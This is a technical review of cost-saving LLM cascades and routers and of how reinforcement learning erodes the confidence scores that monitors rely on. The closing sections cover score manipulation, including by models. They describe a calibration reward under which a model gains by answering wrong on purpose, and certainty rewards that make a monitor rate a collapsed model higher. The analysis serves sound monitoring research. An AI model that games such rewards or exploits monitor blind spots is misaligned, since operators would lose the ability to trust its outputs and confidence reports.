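Other routers pick a model before any answer is generated. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) describes several designs, such as classifiers that predict whether each model will answer correctly and retrieval systems that find similar past queries and pick the model that did best on them. These routers take the query's text or a numerical encoding of it as input, and they learn from records of how the models did on earlier queries. A cascade can instead use log-probabilities or agreement between samples, with no training beyond setting a threshold.

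A cascade also has more evidence than a router of this kind, because it decides after the small model has answered. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that the answers a cascade accepts should be better than the small model's average, since the confidence check filters out some bad ones. The paper also warns that a cascade isn't necessarily cheaper than calling the large model directly.

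### The break-even condition

Suppose one answer from the small model costs 1 unit and one from the large model costs g units. The monitor draws k answers from the small model for each query, and the system escalates a share r of the queries. The average costs per query are

cascade: k + rg

always using the large model: g

The cascade is cheaper if k + rg < g. Moving rg to the right gives k < g(1 − r), and therefore

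g > k / (1 − r)

With one sample and 30% escalation, routing saves money if the large model costs more than 1.43 times as much as the small one. With ten samples, that threshold rises to 14.3 times, or 11.1 times at 10% escalation.

The escalation rate, r, depends on how good the signal is. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (Ahuja, 2026) splits it into errors the rule catches and right answers it escalates needlessly. If the small model is wrong on 30% of queries, and the rule escalates 80% of the wrong answers (its power) and 10% of the right ones (its false-alarm rate), then r = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 31%. The rate can rise after deployment if queries get harder or if someone writes queries that trigger escalation.

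A router that chooses in advance runs only one model per query, so it costs (1 − r) + rg plus a small amount for the router itself. A cascade with one sample costs r units more, the price of the small model's discarded answers. At r = 0.3 and g = 25, the costs are 8.2 and 8.5, a small difference, but cascades become expensive when they use repeated sampling.

Real prices leave less room for sampling than one might expect. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) lists August 2026 prices for 14 models. For four pairs of these models, each from a single company, the table shows the escalation rate at which a cascade stops saving money, assuming both models write answers of the same length.

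| Large and small model | Ratio of output prices | Limit with 1 sample | With 5 samples | With 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna | 25 | 96% | 80% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 80% | No saving | No saving |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.2 | 69% | No saving | No saving |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.1 | 68% | No saving | No saving |

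Pairing models from different companies widens the price gap. Claude Fable 5 costs about 179 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a cascade of the two could draw ten samples per query from the cheaper model and escalate up to 94% of queries before it lost money. When the price gap is narrow, a cascade can afford only one sample per query, so in practice it needs a signal such as log-probabilities, which many of the newest closed models no longer return.

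Ahuja argues that the condition is easier to meet when the operator already owns the hardware for the small model. An extra answer then costs close to nothing, g becomes very large, and almost any cascade saves money. Below a certain cost ratio, even a random signal saves money. Suppose the small model is wrong on 30% of queries and the large one on 10%, and the operator accepts 2 percentage points more errors than the large model makes. The system can then use the small model's answers for a random 10% of queries, which saves money if a small-model answer costs less than a tenth of a large-model answer. On owned hardware, signal quality determines how *much* the cascade saves. The small model still uses electricity and adds delay, though, and sampling multiplies both.

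### Semantic entropy on school mathematics

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested whether semantic entropy can be used to decide when a cascade should escalate. They used Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and used the ratio of their sizes as the cost ratio, so g = 12. For each of 250 GSM8K problems, they computed semantic entropy from the final results of ten answers by the small model. If the system didn't escalate, it returned an answer from the largest group of matching results.

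The small model was right on 37.2% of the problems and the large one on 48.4%. A perfect router, which picks a model that is right whenever there is one, would have reached 57.2%. The table gives the AUROC of three signals for three events.

| Signal | Small model wrong | Small model wrong and large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
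| Average surprisal of one answer | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.490 |
| Number of steps in the official solution | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.633 |

Semantic entropy was good at finding the small model's errors, and its AUROC was almost the same, 0.863, on a second sample of 150 problems. When the system used semantic entropy to escalate 56% of the problems, its accuracy was 52.8%, which is 9.3 points higher than when it escalated the same number at random. It was also 4.4 points more accurate than the large model, because it kept the small model's answers to some problems that only the small model solved.

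The cascade still cost more than always using the large model. Taking ten samples from the small model and escalating 56% of problems cost 10 + 0.56 × 12, or 16.7 units, against 12 for the large model alone. The cascade would have broken even only if the large model cost 23 times as much as the small one. At the actual ratio of 12, it had to escalate fewer than one problem in six to save money, and at about that rate its accuracy was 42.4%, well below the large model's.

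The nine-point gain over random escalation is also less impressive than it seems, because the two methods escalate the same number of queries but differ in total cost. Random escalation doesn't need the ten samples used to compute entropy, so by the paper's accounting it costs 6.7 units at the same escalation rate.

Pishehvar and colleagues then varied the number of samples. Five samples gave an AUROC of 0.865 for the small model's errors, which was as good as ten samples, while three gave 0.791. The table shows their results for several settings. "Combined" means semantic entropy together with surprisal.

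| Samples | Signal | Escalated | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always the large model | None | 100% | 48.4% | 12.0 |
| 10 | Semantic entropy | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |
| 5 | Semantic entropy | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| 5 | Combined | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
| 3 | Combined | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |

With five samples, the cascade became cheaper than the large model and slightly more accurate. The best saving was a modest 18%, and it may not hold on new data because the researchers chose these settings using the same 250 problems they evaluated them on. The cheapest setting solved only six more problems than the large model.

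The models' low scores are another reason for caution. An accuracy of 48.4% is poor for a 12-billion-parameter model on school word problems, and the limit of 256 tokens per answer may have cut many solutions short. Truncated solutions would tend to end in arbitrary numbers that disagree with each other, which would make errors unusually easy to detect with semantic entropy. With a stronger large model, there would also be fewer problems that only the small model solves.

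### Checking a claimed saving

Pishehvar and colleagues had earlier obtained a result that looked just as good on synthetic arithmetic problems, which varied in their number of digits and operations. Semantic entropy, computed from ten samples per problem and a model that grouped them, detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs on the same 96 problems. They then scored each problem by multiplying its number of digits by its number of operations, which takes one line of code and no model. This simple measure of difficulty had AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830, so semantic entropy had no clear advantage over it.

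Any test of an escalation signal should therefore include a difficulty baseline. On GSM8K, semantic entropy beat the baseline by 0.22 AUROC, even though the baseline was the number of steps in the official solution, which a router couldn't know in advance. Without this comparison, the two benchmarks look alike, because semantic entropy's AUROC was well over 0.8 on both.

The choice of prediction target matters as much. Most studies measure how well a signal predicts that the small model is wrong, but escalation helps only if the large model is also right. On GSM8K, a perfect detector of the small model's errors would have escalated 62.8% of the problems, and the large model would have solved only a third of those. Easy questions don't need the large model, and both models fail on the hardest ones, so escalation helps mostly on questions of medium difficulty. A signal that rises steadily with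 difficulty sends the hardest questions to the large model first, even though it can't answer them. The opposite failure occurs when the small model repeats an error in every sample, because the cascade then keeps the wrong answer instead of escalating.

A router can be more accurate than the large model only if the small model gets some questions right that the large one gets wrong. In the synthetic arithmetic, 2 of the 96 problems were of this kind, so even a perfect router would have gained only 2.1 points. Pishehvar and colleagues dropped a third benchmark, PopQA, partly for this reason. Its questions are about obscure people and places, and in a small preliminary sample the large model answered 28% of them correctly, including every one that the small model got right.

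That check concerns accuracy, but a cascade can save money without improving it. On the PopQA sample, the small model was right 12% of the time. A perfect router could have matched the large model by escalating only the 16% of questions that the small model got wrong and the large model could solve. Including one small-model answer per question, this would have cost 2.9 units, compared with 12 for sending everything to the large model. A perfect error detector would have escalated all 88% that the small model got wrong and cost 11.6 units, saving almost nothing. A signal that detects only the small model's doubt can't capture the larger saving because it doesn't identify which questions the large model could solve.

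The totals above leave out the cost of the extra model that groups the samples, and the delay before the large model starts. Pishehvar and colleagues also tried a cheaper method that looks up similar past questions and takes a vote based on their outcomes. Its AUROC for the small model's errors on GSM8K was 0.607, against 0.872 for semantic entropy in the same comparison. They put the method's cost at 6.8 units per question, 57% of the large model's. Building the collection of 150 past questions cost 3,300 units, which the system would recover after about 635 questions.

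Nearly all of that saving comes from assuming that the system escalates 56% of the questions. Random escalation at the same rate costs 6.7 units. The total of 6.8 also omits the small model's answers to the other 44%, which add 0.44 units. To show that the lookup is worth having, one would need the routed system's accuracy as well as its cost.

### Adding a third model

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found that cascades of more than two models rarely beat shorter ones. It tested eight models on five benchmarks with nine signals. For each of 500 budgets, a search over half of the questions picked the models and thresholds, and the other half measured the result. Cascades of up to two models were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the budget. Allowing three, four or five models, which could let a medium-sized model handle queries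 of medium difficulty, brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

Some of the gain from using two models probably has little to do with confidence. If a budget falls between the prices of the two models, a single-model policy is limited to the cheaper one and leaves money unspent. With a cascade, that money can go toward escalating some queries to the more expensive model, which would help even if the queries were chosen at random.

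Bouchard also derives a formula for the part that does come from the signal. For two models whose answers are either right or wrong, the gain over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is

a_S(1 − a_S)(A_S − ½) − a_L(1 − a_L)(A_L − ½)

where a_S and a_L are the accuracies of the small and large models, A_S is the AUROC with which the score predicts that the small model is right, and A_L is the same for the large model. The second term counts *against* the signal. If low confidence also means that the large model will fail, escalating those queries achieves less.

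Pishehvar and colleagues' GSM8K figures are a good test of the formula. The first term is 0.372 × 0.628 × 0.371, or 0.087, and the second is 0.484 × 0.516 × 0.139, or 0.035. The predicted gain is therefore 5.2 points, which is about the average of the gains they report at different escalation rates. If semantic entropy had been unrelated to the large model's success, the gain would have been 8.7 points.

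The second term also helps explain why longer chains don't help. Bouchard simulated scores that predicted each model's own correctness with an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real confidence scores. Adding a third model then gained 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. When the simulated scores also reflected how hard a question was for the other models, the AUROC stayed at 0.9 but the gain disappeared. Real scores probably reflect much of this shared difficulty, so detecting the small model's errors more accurately wouldn't necessarily make a third model worthwhile.

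Bouchard proves a rule for setting the thresholds in a longer chain. At the best setting, escalating a query right at any threshold brings the same expected gain in accuracy per unit of extra cost. If this rate were higher at one threshold than at another, an operator could escalate more queries at the first and fewer at the second, and gain accuracy for the same money.

### Agreement between several small models

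A system can also ask several different small models instead of asking one repeatedly. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, had two or three small models answer each query and scored how similar the answers were. If agreement was high, the system returned the answer closest to the others. Otherwise, it called Llama 3.1 70B. This method needs no log-probabilities, so it works with closed models. The table shows quality when the whole system can use up to 40% of the computation that the 70B model would need. Each task has its own quality measure, and higher is better.

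| Task | Agreement | Best token confidence | 70B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| CNN/DailyMail, summaries | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English translation | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA, questions without a passage | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

Routing on agreement between small models matched or came close to the large model on three of the four tasks. Soiffer and colleagues attribute the weak result on TriviaQA to its short answers and to poor small models, which disagree so often that their disagreement carries little information.

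The break-even calculation suggests a further reason, the computation needed to run three small models. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, the three models for SQuAD need about 14% of what the 70B model needs, which leaves enough of the 40% budget to escalate about 26% of queries. The three models for TriviaQA need about 27%, which leaves enough for only 13%. A cascade that starts with just Llama 3.1 8B could escalate about 29%. Averaged over all escalation rates and ignoring the small models' computation, agreement and token confidence did about equally well on TriviaQA (0.772 and 0.774), so most of the gap at the fixed budget is probably due to running three models.

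Agreement also reduced delay. On SQuAD the system reached 98% of the large model's quality in 163 milliseconds, compared with 410 for the large model. These times assume that the small models run in parallel on separate hardware. An operator running them one after another would lose much of the benefit.

### Confidence as a trigger for longer reasoning

Many models can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first, so one model can serve as both stages of a cascade. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three open models, which answered directly, then answered again with reasoning if confidence in the direct answer was low. A direct answer takes a few tokens while reasoning takes hundreds, so the cost of the first attempt barely matters, and the saving depends almost entirely on how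 well the confidence score shows when reasoning is needed.

They compared four signals on seven datasets: perplexity, the gap between the two most likely tokens, the model's stated confidence, and the probability it gives to "True" when asked if its answer is correct. They used a tenth of the questions to set a threshold for each signal, aiming to keep accuracy within one percentage point of what the model gets when it reasons on every question. The table shows the signal that reduced reasoning most for each model.

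| Model | Signal | Questions with reasoning | Tokens saved, as a share of all reasoning | Reasoning needed by a perfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Gap between the top two tokens | 68% | 13% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | Probability of "True" | 74% | 19% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Probability of "True" | 91% | 7% | 42% |

The paper's headline 25–30% reduction in reasoning is measured in questions. The reduction in tokens is much smaller, presumably because the questions that skip reasoning would have needed little of it. No signal worked for all three models. The gap between the top two tokens was the best signal for GPT-OSS 20B but useless for both Qwen models, because the threshold sent every question to reasoning. The probability of "True" was best for the Qwen models but let GPT-OSS 20B skip reasoning on fewer than 5% of questions.

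The saving also depended on the type of question. On common-sense questions, such as whether a swan would fit in a shoebox, the two larger models could often skip the reasoning without losing accuracy. On GSM8K, direct answers were wrong so often that the reasoning was usually needed. An operator would have to test the signal for each model and type of question. Using the type of question alone to decide when to skip the reasoning might achieve much of the saving.

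### Limiting errors across several stages

A saving is worth little if the cheap model's errors reach users unnoticed. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend conformal risk control to a chain of models in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*. They count a stage's errors as a share of all queries, including those the stage never answers. If the second model accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets 2 wrong, its error rate on accepted answers is 20%, but it adds 2 percentage points to the system's error rate. Each query has at most one accepted answer, so the stages' contributions add up exactly to the system's error rate.

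The operator can therefore divide an overall limit among the stages and test each one on separate labelled data. The test uses the same formula that limits false alarms for a single threshold, but counts accepted wrong answers instead. If any stage exceeds its share, the system doesn't use the cascade. Testing each stage shows which one failed, but it can also reject a cascade whose total is within the limit. On GSM8K with a limit of 25%, the three stages added up to 18.2%, yet the cascade failed because the last stage came to 3.12%, above its share of 3.07%.

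The guarantee held in the experiments, but the limits were very loose. Sun and colleagues report their main results for a limit of 45% wrong answers, and the strictest limits the cascades met were between 30% and 40%, depending on the dataset. The cascade also did worse than GLM-4-9B, the middle of its three models. The table compares the two, with costs for each dataset shown relative to a simpler router.

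| Dataset | Accuracy of the cascade | Cost | Accuracy of the middle model alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

The middle model was cheaper and more accurate on all three. It costs only 1.67 times as much as the smallest model, so trying the smallest model first saves money only if at least 60% of queries don't need to be passed on. The smallest model got 45% of the GSM8K problems wrong, so a cascade is inaccurate if it accepts many of that model's answers and expensive if it rejects most of them.

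Sun and colleagues also compared their method with another certified cascade, which draws 16 samples at each stage. On MMLU, that cascade was 85.0% accurate and cost 34.6 units per query, while the largest model alone was 88.3% accurate and cost 4.8 units. The cascade's first model costs 1 unit per sample, so the cascade spends 16 units, more than three times the price of the largest model, before its first decision.

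### When a learned router does better

A learned router avoids the cost of a first attempt, but it has to predict from the query alone which model will succeed. Benchmarks suggest this is hard. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models on 21 datasets and found that most performed about the same, and that several, including commercial ones, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the averages as 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router, and 91.6 for a perfect choice on every query. Some of the 91.6 must be luck, since one of the 33 models will often guess right.

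Choosing the best model for each dataset with hindsight scored 73.1, higher than any router. Lee's experiment also supports fixed assignments. All 14 models answered 294 questions in three languages, covering seven types of task from mathematics to calling software tools. A fixed table that assigns one model to each type of question got 262 right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69. Lee built and tested the table on the same questions, so the accuracy gain may be overstated. Repeating the experiment with identical settings changed 5.4% of the individual results, and Lee cautions against reading much into small differences. The lower price is more convincing because total costs changed by less than 4% between the two runs. An operator considering a cascade or a learned router should first check whether it beats such a table.

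Learned routing does better when the same kinds of query recur often and the operator has records of which model handled them well. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *RouteNLP*, worked with a company where more than 70% of queries were routine. Their router, a small classifier that reads the query and the type of task, picks one of four models, the most expensive of which costs about 800 times as much as the cheapest. If the chosen model's tokens have low probabilities, the system sends the query to the next model up. It also uses these escalated queries to train the cheaper models further. The table gives quality and cost relative to always using the most expensive model, GPT-4 Turbo.

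| System | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule by type of task | 94.3% | 19.8% |
| FrugalGPT, an earlier cascade | 96.7% | 28.4% |
| RouteNLP without further training of the cheap models | 96.1% | 20.3% |
| RouteNLP without escalation | 95.2% | 13.4% |
| RouteNLP, complete | 97.1% | 15.9% |

The third row is the fairest comparison with the first two, because those systems used the cheap models as they were. In that row, the router with escalation cost about as much as the fixed rule and retained 1.8 points more quality. It cost much less than FrugalGPT, with slightly lower quality. In the complete system, escalating on a confidence score raised quality by 1.9 points and cost by 2.5 points. The score seems to work well as a backup for a router that already picks a suitable model for most queries. In an eight-week trial with about 5,000 customer-service queries a day, the complete system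 reduced costs by 58%.

Training a signal to predict the benefit of escalation, not just the small model's errors, can also help. Bouchard trained one version to predict how much better the next model would do, using an encoding of the query and the first answer. It gave the most accurate two-model cascades on three of the five benchmarks but the least accurate on MMLU. Because it uses the text, it is no longer content-blind. Pishehvar and colleagues report that a probe on the small model's activations, trained to predict when escalation helps, raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.895. Their test had only 26 questions, and routed accuracy rose by one question.

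Anything learned from past queries is reliable only if future ones are similar. Guo and colleagues set RouteNLP's confidence thresholds so that at most 5% of queries would get an unsatisfactory answer that the system failed to escalate. When they moved the system to a new subject area, the rate rose to 8.1%.

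## What happens when a score is optimised or manipulated?

An operator calibrates a threshold on the model as it was when tested, but developers keep training their models. Further training can change a score as a side effect, or it can reward the score directly. People who would gain from a different score can also try to change it on purpose, and so can models. These cases differ in how badly they damage a monitor and in who can prevent the damage.

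### Why training on checkable answers lowers entropy

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the standard way to train reasoning models. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks the final results, and training makes the answers that passed more probable. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), turns each answer's reward r into an advantage:

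A = (r − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones.

This reward gives no credit for variety, but a model that splits its probability evenly between two correct answers gets the same expected reward as one that puts it all on a single correct answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in stating that any model with the maximum expected reward must put all its probability on a single correct answer. Its proof shows only that the single-answer model is one of the best solutions. Since the reward doesn't favour that model over the other, the drift towards low entropy must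 come from how training reaches a solution.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, use an approximation that explains the drift. If an update changes each token's logit by a small amount Δz(v), the entropy at that step changes by about

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log p(v), Δz(v) )

with the covariance taken over the model's own probabilities. Entropy falls when the update favours tokens that were already likely. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raising the top token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.03 nats, while raising the least likely token's logit by the same amount increases it by about 0.015. The model produces the top token seven times as often as the least likely one, so right answers usually contain the top token, and training reinforces it. The approximation predicted the direction of the change in 42 of 44 comparisons between successive checkpoints.

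Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the fall in entropy. GRPO limits how much a token's probability can rise in one round of updates. Raising this limit from 20% to 28% stopped the fall by letting rare tokens in right answers gain more probability. Training on less varied problems made the fall worse.

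A model's entropy often falls as its answers improve. *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes an empirical formula from earlier work, R = −a·exp(H) + b, in which performance R rises as entropy H falls and can't exceed b − a. The formula implies that answers improve only as entropy falls, but Jin and colleagues avoided this trade-off by adding an entropy bonus that applied only when entropy dropped below its level before training. Entropy then stayed near that level, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, ended higher than without the bonus.

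### Higher confidence in right and wrong answers

A model should become more confident as it learns to solve more problems, but its confidence also rises when it is wrong, which is a problem for monitoring. Before GRPO training, Jin and colleagues' model gave correct answers a higher average log-probability per token than incorrect ones. After training, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller.

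They also varied a fixed bonus for entropy. Two small positive bonuses reduced the overconfidence and kept more of the gap, and the larger one worked better. A negative bonus, which pushes entropy down, made both problems worse. This supports a causal link between losing entropy and losing the signal, although the experiment used a single model trained on mathematics.

Ma and colleagues report similar changes for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their measure of overconfidence, the average amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, leaving out any underconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

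A fixed threshold would no longer work after these changes. Suppose an operator had flagged outputs with a confidence below 0.9, just above the original average. With the new average and variance, at most about 14% of outputs could score below 0.9, whatever the shape of the distribution (by Cantelli's inequality). The operator can choose a new threshold, but it may not separate right from wrong answers as well as the old one did. A smaller gap between the two groups' average scores makes them harder to tell apart unless the scores within each group also become less spread out. AUROC would capture both effects, so an operator should measure it again after such training.

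Some overconfidence comes from a detail of the training algorithm. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of chance events and rewarded them with the log-probability they had given to the actual outcome. In an artificial task with 20 kinds of event, the model trained with GRPO answered 1% or 99% for every kind, whatever the true rate. Training with PPO or RLOO produced well-calibrated answers, and so did a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of sampled answers.

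A group of two answers shows why dividing by the standard deviation does harm. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model says 80% in one answer and 95% in the other. The 95% answer's reward is 0.17 higher than the other's if the event happens and 1.39 lower if it doesn't, which makes it 0.30 lower on average. But the division turns any difference between two rewards into +1 and −1. The 95% answer then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so training favours it.

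Bereket and Leskovec repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and real data on whether switching off a gene strongly affects a cell.

| Algorithm | Average calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy was nearly the same in every row, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The remedy would probably work only partly on problems with fixed answers. For each of these problems, the division scales all the advantages by the same factor, so it doesn't favour bold answers in this way, and the drift towards already likely tokens remains.

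### Which uncertainty disappeared?

A fall in entropy can be good news or bad news. Yu and colleagues make this precise by splitting the entropy of a model's complete answers Y to a problem:

H(Y) = H(R) + p₊ H(Y | right) + p₋ H(Y | wrong)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, and H(R) is the uncertainty about which the model will give. The equation is exact if a fixed rule determines which answers are right.

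Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a problem, two right and two wrong. Its entropy is 1.39 nats and its accuracy is 50%. Training then leaves it with two equally likely answers.

| Answers that remain | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right ones | 0.69 | 100% |
| One right and one wrong | 0.69 | 50% |
| Both wrong ones | 0.69 | 0% |

Total entropy falls by half in every row, so an operator can't use it to tell whether the model has improved. Monitors usually record average token entropy instead, but it mixes right and wrong answers in the same way.

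Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with six algorithms each and found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 36% to 71% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In another run, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% in 400 steps. Answers grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a properly marked final result fell from 95% to 1%. Monitoring answer length and formatting would have revealed this failure without log-probabilities.

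In the same experiments, on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, wrong answers still had higher average token entropy than right ones in all 12 comparisons. The difference was statistically clear in ten, and the two exceptions were the GTPO models. Training on checkable answers therefore weakens entropy as a sign of error but doesn't always make it useless. Yu and colleagues did each training run only once and used one family of models, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

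### Rewarding the model for being certain

Answer keys and test programs are expensive, so some researchers reward the model's own certainty instead. The idea has some logic behind it, because confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which uses GRPO but replaces the correctness reward with self-certainty. For one step with a vocabulary of |V| tokens, self-certainty is

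KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/|V|) Σ_v log( |V| · p(v) )

and the reward is the average over all steps. It measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.32, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.98. Entropy can't fall below zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it by pushing unlikely tokens closer to zero.

After ten training steps, Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1% on GSM8K with Intuitor and 75.8% with GRPO, which used the correct answers. By the end of training, GRPO was slightly ahead on mathematics, but Intuitor did better on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench (15.3% against 8.5%). With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, part of the gain came from learning the chat format, since before this training the model had produced mostly gibberish and scored 0.2% on GSM8K.

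Results from longer use have been worse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) tested four certainty rewards on programming problems: self-certainty, low token entropy, high log-probability and a large gap between the two most likely tokens. The team, two of whose members had also worked on Intuitor, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with each reward and compared the results with those of GRPO, which used test cases.

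| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | GRPO, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

Short answers got higher certainty scores regardless of the problem's difficulty, so the models stopped reasoning at length. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% at step 30 with the token entropy reward, above the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100. Accuracy then levelled off or declined under all four certainty rewards, and the model trained on self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200. Entropy barely fell under GRPO here, so the side effect described earlier varies considerably between set-ups.

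The more important result for monitoring is that certainty rewards raised the scores of correct and incorrect programs alike, and the two groups' scores overlapped more than they did after GRPO. Training on certainty therefore made it less useful for distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones.

The damage was also harder to undo later in training. A self-certainty run switched to GRPO at step 50 reached 15.1% after 40 more steps, about the same as using GRPO from the start. Switching at step 105 gave only 12.0%. GRPO learns from differences between a model's answers, and a model with very little entropy gives mostly similar answers.

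*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a more extreme collapse. Qwen3-1.7B, trained with Intuitor, had an accuracy on MATH of 73.4% at step 30 and zero at step 80. Over the same period, its self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 and its entropy fell from 0.096 to 0.028. A monitor that rated outputs by confidence would have rated the model higher at step 80 than at step 30. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also fell to zero while its certainty rose.

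Lu and colleagues construct a small example in which gain and collapse have the same cause. A model chooses between three answers: a hesitant wrong one, a fairly certain right one and a very certain wrong one. Their certainties d are 0, 1 and 2, and their initial probabilities p₀ are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Training on certainty changes the probabilities to

p(b) ∝ p₀(b) · exp(d_b · θ)

where θ grows as training continues.

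| θ | Hesitant wrong answer | Right answer | Very certain wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 95% |

At first, probability moves mainly from the low-certainty wrong answer to the right one. Later it moves from the right answer to the wrong answer with very high certainty. That answer initially appeared only once in a hundred attempts, too rarely to matter, so a test on the original model would have found little wrong with certainty as a signal. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the example leaves out most of what happens in real training, but it shows that collapse can happen without a bug or bad luck.

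Simple repairs did not help much. Accuracy still ended at zero when training ignored a random 10% of the answers, and at 15.1% when it ignored 40%. When training rewarded only the two most certain of eight answers, accuracy peaked at 75.9% but ended at 6.1%. Lu and colleagues' method does better. It rewards an answer only if it beats most of the others at several levels of certainty, from its most certain tokens to its least certain. With it, Qwen3-1.7B finished at an average of 45.3% on 12 benchmarks, up from 39.2% before training.

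Stopping training early also works, since even Intuitor's best checkpoint averaged 43.5%. But identifying the best checkpoint requires labels, which certainty rewards were meant to make unnecessary.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can reward a model for stating its confidence *accurately*, not for being confident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the reward that one such method uses:

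R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the model is right with probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². It is smallest at c = p, so honesty pays best.

This design can go wrong if the penalty is weighted too heavily. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that some rewards give a model an incentive to answer incorrectly so that its confidence will be accurate. Suppose a developer multiplies the penalty by a weight w, and the model has a probability p of answering correctly. An honest attempt then scores p − w·p(1 − p) on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0. With w = 2, the deliberate error scores higher whenever p is below 50%. With w = 1, the honest attempt scores p² on average, which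 is never below zero. The paper derives general conditions that rule out this incentive.

Ma and colleagues found that when a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, the update that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. Two methods that combined both aims in one reward improved calibration on AIME 2024 but lowered accuracy compared with GRPO. Ma and colleagues' method, which rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, matched GRPO's accuracy and cut the average calibration error from 0.435 in the untrained Qwen3-8B to 0.128.

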